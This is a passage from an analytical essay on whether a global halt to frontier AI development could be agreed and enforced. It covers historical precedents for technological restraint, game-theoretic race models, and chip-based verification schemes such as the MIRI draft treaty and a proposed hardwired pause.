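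The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments is good evidence that scientists can stop, but rather poor evidence about whether the Asilomar protocols that followed would have contained a real danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper against loosening AI rules to win a race, notes that decades of research under those protocols produced no documented public health incident. If the experiments were nearly harmless, however, as most biologists now think, there would have been few incidents under any rules.

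### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Nearly thirty years later there is no credible report of a cloned human baby. Grace finds this case telling because countries with quite different cultures adopted the same restraint without negotiating it, even though, in her view, genetically altering or cloning humans could have made them more competitive.

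Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage. This seems right, because a cloned genius would still have to grow up, and a government that wanted results within one term would find better uses for its money. Cloning shows that restraint can last when nobody expects a quick advantage from the technology.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. It is a harder test of restraint, because parents who carry a serious disease might want it immediately (though many can already screen embryos and choose a healthy one). Seventy countries prohibit it, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of two girls from embryos that he said he had edited to resist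 HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

A single scientist, He Jiankui, was able to break the rule with common laboratory equipment, and his work became known largely because he wanted it to be. But nobody is known to have done the same since. His punishment may have deterred others, but so may the crudeness of the method. The tool he used, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of DNA and can cause large unintended changes in embryos, including the loss of a whole chromosome.

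That second deterrent is now weakening. Hunt reports that researchers have used base editing, which can change one letter of DNA at a time, on early human embryos. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist in Los Angeles who had considered embryo editing "a non-starter" six years earlier, said the work made it possible again. Investors have noticed too, and Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American startups that were considering the technology in 2025. One closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which tests gene editors on cells from donated embryos. Making a baby this way is still illegal in the United States, but Tie told NPR that it may be time to reconsider (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*, 2026).

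A halt to AI would come under similar pressure as soon as a company claimed to have made superintelligence safe. Supporters of a conditional pause would welcome this if the claim were true, but they would need a way to check it, because the company would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

### Nuclear weapons

The first plan to control nuclear technology failed. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, countries would have surrendered all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation, but the Soviet Union refused. One lesson *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws from the literature is that a plan will not look fair to rivals if it locks in one country's lead. An AI halt proposed by the leading country would have the same problem.

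The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while the other members promised not to acquire any and agreed to inspections. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and went on to build an arsenal, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* recounts.

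Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test of whether humanity can control technology, and think humanity failed it. Nuclear weapons are vastly more powerful than the alternatives, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. But *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that restraint fails whenever the advantage is overwhelming. A defender of the rule could say that many of these countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection instead. South Korea, for example, gave up its programme in the 1970s under American pressure, and American forces stayed in the country.

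If supporters of a halt want to use this case, they also have to deal with the nine exceptions.

The treaty slowed the spread of weapons that the leading powers already had. A halt to superintelligence would have to stop the leaders before any of them built it, and a single exception might defeat the halt. The treaty is therefore good evidence that most countries can be kept from catching up, but weak evidence that the leaders can be made to stop.

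Leaders in a technology have sometimes chosen to stop. Maas notes that nobody built the bomb Edward Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. But a country with hydrogen bombs had little need for either.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the large American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), the US military had approved seven agents and could produce 650 tons a month. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans a whole class of weapons and now has 188 member states, but no provisions for verification.

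The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation with 52 sites. Davis estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that military laboratories employed another 15,000. Biopreparat's scientists used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics, shortly after Berg's letter asked the world's biologists to stop experiments of that kind. The Soviet Union had missile warheads carrying plague available before 1985.

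One clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. A senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979. Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

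Davis thinks the Soviet leaders cheated partly because they could not believe that the United States had given up its biological weapons. American deception may have added to their distrust. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book that describes a covert campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a secret programme. There were also domestic reasons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Soviet biologists had fallen behind in genetic engineering and appealed to the military for support.

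The convention has not been a complete failure. Imperiale and Casadevall note that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the fifty years since it came into force. The United States does not seem to have suffered from disarming first, although it still had nuclear weapons to fall back on. But cheating probably continues. In 2025 the State Department assessed that North Korea had a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

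*Mutually Assured Deregulation* claims that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology constrained bad actors and benefited the countries that complied. But the Biological Weapons Convention did little to constrain the Soviet Union, whose cheating did limited damage because it never used the weapons in a war. A country that secretly built a superintelligence it could control might use it immediately, so the same amount of cheating could matter far more.

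The convention also shows how long a violation can stay hidden when countries promise to comply but nobody inspects them. It does not show that inspections would have failed, since nobody tried them until 1991. Western governments had also closed intelligence desks and cut budgets because they believed the problem had gone away.

### Nuclear power and encryption

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would supply more than half of America's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s, and between 1978 and 2013 nobody began building a new reactor in the United States. There was no national ban, but regulators kept adding requirements, costs rose and electricity companies stopped ordering reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares blame regulation for essentially destroying the industry, though slower growth in demand for electricity probably contributed.

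The American retreat from building nuclear reactors is one of the clearest cases of a rich country forgoing a valuable technology for decades, and it did not require a police state. However, the United States had coal and gas as substitutes, and it suffered no great harm when other countries kept building reactors. Americans would find it much harder to accept an AI halt that left other countries free to continue.

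Encryption is the best example for people who doubt that AI can be halted. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given officials a way to read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Companies needed encryption to do business online, and anyone could copy the software at almost no cost. Barnett and colleagues also say the government prosecuted developers, but the best-known investigation, of Phil Zimmermann, ended in 1996 without charges. They give an older example from Britain, which banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but people smuggled the designs abroad.

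AI resembles encryption in some ways. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once developers release their weights (the parameters that training produces). This is a serious obstacle to recalling existing models, but a halt is aimed at training new ones, which takes more than a copy of the software. Training methods are harder to control than the chips used for training. A better method might fit into a short paper, and no government could take it back once it was published.

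### The cases side by side

The codings below are rough judgements, and "disputed" marks those on which informed people disagree.

| Case | Large immediate advantage to a defector? | Close substitutes? | Violations detectable? | Few suppliers? | How long did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | Partly: other experiments | Mostly, once published | One main US funder | 7 months, then rules that the NIH gradually relaxed |
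| Human cloning | No | Yes, for having children | Partly | No | Nearly 30 years so far |
| Heritable genome editing | Small so far | Often: embryo screening | Partly | No | Still holds; one known breach, in 2018 |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly: a nuclear-armed ally | Mostly | Yes | Since 1970, with exceptions |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Yes, for nuclear powers | Poorly | No | No documented state attack in 50 years, but large-scale cheating from the start |
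| US nuclear power | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 35 years without a new start |
| Encryption | Yes | No | Poorly | No | Under 5 years |
| Advanced AI | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes for chips; disputed for how long | No worldwide halt so far |

The table partly supports Barnett and colleagues. Restraint lasted for decades where a defector had little to gain quickly, and it collapsed for encryption, where the gain was large and everything else was unfavourable too. But nuclear weapons also offered a large advantage, and restraint has kept the number of nuclear states far below what it could have been. A plausible reason is that enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants that few can build and inspectors can find. If so, the size of the advantage does not by itself determine whether restraint lasts.

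How AI compares with past technologies depends on two disputed points, how much advantage it gives its developer and whether it has an adequate substitute. The advantage is large if a developer can control what it builds. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it can't, the developer would be worse off than if it had built nothing. Drago and the Mechanize founders disagree about whether AI that assists workers is an adequate substitute for AI that replaces them.

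Violations of a halt on AI might be hard to detect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for building the ability to halt AI, cites the ban on biological weapons and the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer as precedents. But it warns that AI may need more monitoring than other technologies, because the same data centres have many harmless uses and inspectors might struggle to tell these from prohibited work. Scher and colleagues, who would rely on tracking chips, accept that monitoring gets much harder if a few chips, or many small clusters, become enough to develop advanced AI.

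AI currently looks more like nuclear weapons than like encryption, at least for frontier training, but it would become more like encryption as methods improved. Even the nuclear comparison, the more hopeful of the two, is not very reassuring, given how many exceptions the nuclear regime has had.

Maas identifies further conditions that helped countries or institutions stop on their own: the technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. In August 2022 he judged these conditions weak or absent for AI. ChatGPT came out three months later, and companies have since sold one generation of models while training the next, so AI is now even further from meeting the condition about profits.

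### How far the comparisons can be trusted

With only seven past cases, it is easy to find a rule that fits them all and still be wrong about the next one. The table's first four questions, answered only yes or no, allow 16 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. The cases are also not fully independent, since three concern genetics or reproduction and two concern nuclear energy.

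The people making the argument also chose the cases. Grace was looking for technologies that people had slowed out of caution, and Barnett and colleagues were looking for failed controls. A larger sample would help, and Maas has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation. The reasons a technology stalled are often unclear. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early 20th century partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries could explain it just as well, in which case the decline had little to do with restraint.

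Technologies that nobody built leave few records. Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how common restraint has been and too readily assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This is reasonable, but secret violations also leave few records. If no Soviet scientist had defected, the Biological Weapons Convention might look much more successful than it was. It is hard to know whether, overall, the missing records lead people to underestimate restraint or overestimate it.

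There is also very little evidence about permanent bans. Most of the cases in the table are still in progress, and none is much older than fifty years. Maas lists one that lasted far longer, a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The shoguns could maintain the ban partly because they had closed the country to most foreigners, and in 1853 American warships arrived to demand that Japan open.

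## Models of whether rival states would agree to stop

A worldwide halt depends on whether each rival state expects to do better by stopping than by racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, and that any arms control arrangement for superintelligence would therefore be "extremely unstable". A philosophy teacher replied in a 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that Aschenbrenner had misunderstood what kind of race it is. Their disagreement is a question in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

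### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would have done better if both had stayed silent. If the AI race is like this, each state would rather race whether or not its rival stops. Each would then have a reason to cheat on a treaty even if it were certain the other was complying, so the treaty would need penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

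In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game or trust dilemma, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, but otherwise does better to hunt a rabbit. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. If the AI race between two states is a stag hunt, it is stable for both to race and also for both to stop. Each state would want to keep a treaty to stop if it was confident that the other was keeping it, so the treaty would mainly need good verification.

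### A worked example

Suppose that two states can each race to build superintelligence or stop, with invented payoffs. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses 90, whoever causes it. If both stop, each gets 0. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and if both race, they are equally likely to win.

If one state races alone and has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, its expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The expected payoff for the state that stopped is 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 90 = −14. If both race and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, their possible wins and losses balance out, and each has an expected payoff of 0.10 × (−90) = −9. The table gives one state's expected payoffs for three sets of risks, and the other state's are the same.

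| Chance of catastrophe with one racer / two racers | Both stop | It races, the other stops | It stops, the other races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −9 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 20% / 25% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −22.5 | Do what the other does |
| 20% / 30% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −27 | Stop, whatever the other does |

If the risk is 5% when one state races and 10% when both do, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states race and expect −9, when they could have had 0 by both stopping. At 20% and 25% it is a stag hunt. Racing against a state that has stopped now loses 10 on average, so a state does better to stop, but only if its rival does too. At 20% and 30%, joining a race adds so much risk that a state does better to stop even if its rival continues, so neither needs a treaty.

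The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when a state racing alone can no longer expect to gain, which here happens at a 10% chance of catastrophe. In general the threshold is W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same formula and uses it to answer a writer who thought that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, and it falls to 1% for someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

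The formula doesn't include how bad losing is, so the essay concludes that fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but fear of losing still determines how much the two states have to trust each other. At 20% and 25%, a state that stops ends up 10 better off than if it had raced when its rival stops too, and 3.5 worse off when the rival races. It should stop if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that the rival will. If losing is instead as bad as a catastrophe, at 90, the game is still a stag hunt, but stopping alone leaves the state 37.5 worse off than racing, and it needs to be 79% confident that the rival will stop. A version of Aschenbrenner's worry therefore remains, because a halt could be very hard to start even if it would be stable once both sides trusted it.

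Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about trust. They observe that a state needs less confidence in its rival's cooperation as mutual restraint becomes more attractive relative to a race, so verification could be "far from perfect". In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A one-in-nine chance that the other side will cooperate is then enough to justify cooperating. But these payoffs make being left behind only slightly worse than racing, which Aschenbrenner would dispute.

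A government might race to build superintelligence even if it took extinction seriously. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. Suppose it also regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. If it cares only about its own survival, it will build one. But if a treaty reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%, the same government would prefer to stop.

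### How much risk does one more racer add?

In some models, the size of a possible catastrophe does not affect whether the players race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because an AI catastrophe would hit every player equally, the loss appears in the same form on both sides of each player's decision and cancels out, so the players race as if there were no danger. Standard investment theory, by contrast, implies that waiting becomes more valuable as mistakes become more costly.

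A harm cancels out only if a state's choice does not affect how likely the state is to suffer it. That could be nearly true for a state joining a race already under way, if its rival would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. It is false for a state whose rival has stopped, because then all the risk comes from its own decision to race. The argument explains why races are hard to leave, but it is a weak objection to a treaty under which nobody races.

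The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of the early work on game theory, published a model that makes the same point more exactly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each of two countries develops it at a baseline speed or accelerates and neglects safety. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Being first is worth A and being second B, and both countries pay a cost c if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

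(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt when c is larger. If acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and being first is worth 20 more than being second, the left side is 6. A shared cost above 6 makes mutual restraint stable.

But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is. A country whose rival accelerates will bear c either way, so it might as well improve its chance of being first. The worked example differs at 20% and 30% because a second racer there makes a catastrophe much more likely. Whether fear alone could stop a race already under way therefore depends on how much danger each extra racer adds. Abraham and colleagues list that added danger among the assumptions that later models should vary.

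Their baseline speed is also closer to pacing than to a halt, since one country is certain to build the technology whatever they choose.

Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma, because each can threaten to retaliate in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues add repeated play to their model, but the game ends when advanced AI arrives. If that is likely to be many rounds away, restraint can last, provided that it also gives better results in the meantime than mutual acceleration. If it is likely to come soon, there may be no later rounds in which to punish a cheat. This is an argument for reaching an agreement early, but governments may take the danger seriously only when it is close. Another RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China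 sabotage each other, and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

The prospect of sabotage or war also changes the value of racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before anyone finished building it. In the worked example at 5% and 10%, racing alone is worth 5. A 10% chance that the rival responds with a war worth −90 to each side would reduce this to −4.5, enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a world in which threats of sabotage keep AI development slow without a treaty, but predicts that this would be stable only while states can see and disrupt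 each other's projects. It also rates the risk of war in such a world as high.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. They think that a race raises the risk of disaster more than its advocates admit, that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, and that cooperation is a workable alternative. In the example's terms, they assign a higher chance of catastrophe and a smaller prize, and both changes make stopping more attractive. But their conclusion depends on these estimates, and a government with different estimates could race without reasoning incorrectly.

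### The original race model

Most of this work descends from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. All teams have the same level of enmity, which measures how much each would mind another team's success. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

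Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually increases the danger, and that letting teams know more about capabilities can increase it too. In one case, enmity is at its maximum and capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety. By their formulas, two teams take no risks if they know nobody's capability, not even their own. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. With five teams, it is 60% if nobody's capability is known and 67% in each of the other two cases.

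Information does harm because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind gives up safety to stay ahead, while a team without this information has to choose one level of caution for every situation. There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

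Inspectors could confirm that a state has stopped without revealing how capable it is, so these results, which concern knowledge of capability, need not count against the inspections that a halt would need. A more serious limitation is that none of the teams in the model can stop. They choose only how carefully to build, and disaster is never worse for them than a hated rival's success, so the model cannot represent a state that would rather lose than risk extinction.

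### A model of a moratorium

In May 2026 a preprint addressed both gaps. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when it would be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.) Two states each choose to race or pause. A race that succeeds carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a pause removes the risk from that state's own project. Four other quantities determine the best choice:

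- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is a multiple of the value of winning safely, and can exceed 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unclear it is what building superintelligence would take, or whether anyone can build it.

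Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because this is its only real chance to overtake.

In their formulas, the world that two states are in depends partly on the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the value of a safe win. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, two evenly matched states are in Preemption when this ratio is below about 1.6, in Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is higher. The ratio in the worked example is 4. Under the same assumptions, if one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make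 the same choice, Subversion occurs at ratios between about 1.4 and 3.6. A smaller prize or greater uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. For evenly matched states, doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold between Preemption and Trust from 1.6 to about 0.8.

A moratorium is in both states' interest when they consider catastrophe sufficiently worse than losing, and it is easiest to reach when winning would bring only modest gains and neither state is sure of winning. Roussel and colleagues think that competition still dominates today, but that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume because fear of uncontrolled AI has grown since 2023. They cite polls, expert statements, safety summits and new government institutes. This is decent evidence that scientists and the public are worried, but weaker evidence about leaders, who can sign a summit declaration without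 giving up much.

In this model, a state that "pauses" keeps working on superintelligence but with great care, which the model assumes removes all the risk. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning. The results therefore support careful development more directly than a halt in which nobody builds superintelligence. Such a halt would be less attractive if states badly wanted what superintelligence could give them, and more attractive if no amount of care could make it safe.

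Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. The states choose once, whereas real governments could pause until further safety work seemed less valuable than getting ahead. The model has only two states and two options, and the researchers expect that adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium. The race also ends with the first superintelligence, although a loser might go on to build its own.

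### Who supplies the numbers

The probabilities in all these models are inputs that nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% for the risk from racing after looking at surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk, a mutual pause between evenly matched states would be stable only if they rated catastrophe at about 2.9 times the value of a safe win, rather than 1.6 times. Governments can use the models to work out what follows from a given estimate of the danger, but not to choose the estimate.

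Governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose that one believes the 5% and 10% figures from the worked example and the other believes 20% and 25%. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would stop if its rival did, but since its rival is racing, it expects −22.5 from racing and −26 from stopping, so it races too. One sceptical government is enough to prevent the halt, even though the other thinks the race is a terrible mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

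States are made up of people and companies with their own interests. A president may care more about the next election than about dangers that would arrive after it. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence would also gain enormous power over their own country. Racing could therefore attract a leader or a company even when it was bad for the state. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see it as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. If that person valued winning at 90 instead of 10, racing against a rival who had stopped would look worthwhile to them at any risk of catastrophe below 50%.

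## Studies of whether a halt could be enforced, and for how long

The United States and China do not trust each other enough to stop without inspections. Nearly all researchers who have worked out what inspectors could look for start with chips.

### Why the plans control chips

Restricting what models can do would be best, but such a rule might come too late because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Training methods are also easy to copy and hide. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and frontier training needs a great many of them.

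Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of where enforcement of an AI treaty would break down, reports that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it gets its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Each machine travels in 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one.

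Frontier training also uses huge numbers of chips for a long time. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Anyone doing this in secret would have to pretend for months that the chips were doing something else.

Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, and satellites can photograph the large cooling plants needed to remove the heat.

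Running a finished model is much easier to hide than training one. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a few, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) The plans therefore aim to prevent anyone from training dangerous models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, argues that once a dangerous model exists, controls on training matter less and governments have to control inference, the running of trained models.

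### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s. The cluster limit supports the training cap because, by their estimate, 16 H100s running efficiently would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could still train a small model.

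A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are free to download. No treaty could recall them, but this limit would stop people from developing them into much more capable models.

Suppose that a company owns 1,000 H100s when the treaty comes into force. It would deal with the treaty roughly like this:

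1. Within 120 days, its government registers the cluster with the treaty's technical body, giving the location, the number and type of chips and their serial numbers. The government updates the register every 90 days. The company keeps ownership, though it might have to move the chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.
2. Inspectors get continuous access. They can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the company's declared work to check that it did what it claimed.
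3. If the company wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, it submits its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing, and the company may use only methods from an approved list.
4. If the inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the company has to switch them off.
5. If it wants to sell the chips, the technical body needs 14 days' notice and must approve the transfer. Broken chips count as working ones until an inspector has watched someone destroy them.

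New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making chips. The United States and China would initially run the treaty through a two-member council, in which each could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body could make exceptions to the training limits for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Anyone who tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans, and after that members could act to disrupt the project. Peter Barnett thinks this might include military force in extreme cases. He expects that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would also be worried enough to punish others.

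This is plausible for small countries, but less so for the United States and China, which matter most. It's hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres when both have nuclear weapons. The most credible penalty for either one cheating is probably that the other would start training again, so the treaty would depend on each side noticing the other's cheating in time.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in the draft are guesses. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify a ceiling on training compute. One sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. A higher ceiling is easier to enforce, because breaking it takes more chips, but it is also more likely to be above the level at which models become dangerous.

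### The hardwired pause

Under the MIRI draft, companies would keep chips capable of training, and inspectors would monitor how they used them. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper that proposes changing the chips themselves, which they call a "hardwired" pause.

Training and inference both involve enormous amounts of multiplication, but training also has to calculate and apply changes to the parameters. Designers can make a chip that is fast at inference but practically useless for training. One way is to restrict the operations that only training needs. A more drastic way is to build the parameters of one approved model into the circuits, where nobody can change them.

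Factories would switch from making training-capable chips to making inference-only ones. Inspectors would register existing training-capable chips and check that nobody was using them for training. Owners would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived, until hardly anyone could train a frontier model. Some training-capable chips might survive in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would have to declare their work.

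Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article by three of the paper's authors, say that such a pause could last a decade or more. The figure depends on several assumptions:

- The United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is pausing. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the paper studies only this case.
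- No country secretly builds its own supply chain for training-capable chips.
- Governments find and register the vast majority of existing chips.
- Cheating that matters takes hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.
- Training does not become efficient too quickly.

The assumption about supply chains is the strongest. China has been trying for years to make advanced chips without foreign help, and Fithian says it can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs parts from abroad. The assumption about the size of cheating is reasonable today, since he says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. But it gets weaker every year as training methods improve, and the article gives no figure for how fast they can improve before ten years becomes unrealistic.

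The hardwired pause has one clear advantage over the MIRI draft, a longer breakout time. The term comes from nuclear arms control, and here it means how long a country would need to build a forbidden system after openly abandoning the agreement. *AI breakout time* recommends designing an AI pause around breakout time and cites the nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. A country that left the MIRI treaty would still have data centres full of chips that can train AI, so it could resume almost immediately. Scher and colleagues accept this in order to keep AI services running. They think decommissioning the chips and their supply chain could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more.

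Replacing the chips would lengthen breakout time while keeping the services running, and the present economic benefits come from inference. But this works only once the old chips are gone. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last a few years, so in its early years a hardwired pause would need much the same inspections as the MIRI treaty.

The pause might also be harder to end, because the world would have few chips left to train with if researchers solved alignment in year six. Some supporters would consider that a reasonable safeguard against ending the pause too soon. Another problem, which the English version of the article in Mint acknowledges, is that the developers of the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

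### Finding hidden data centres

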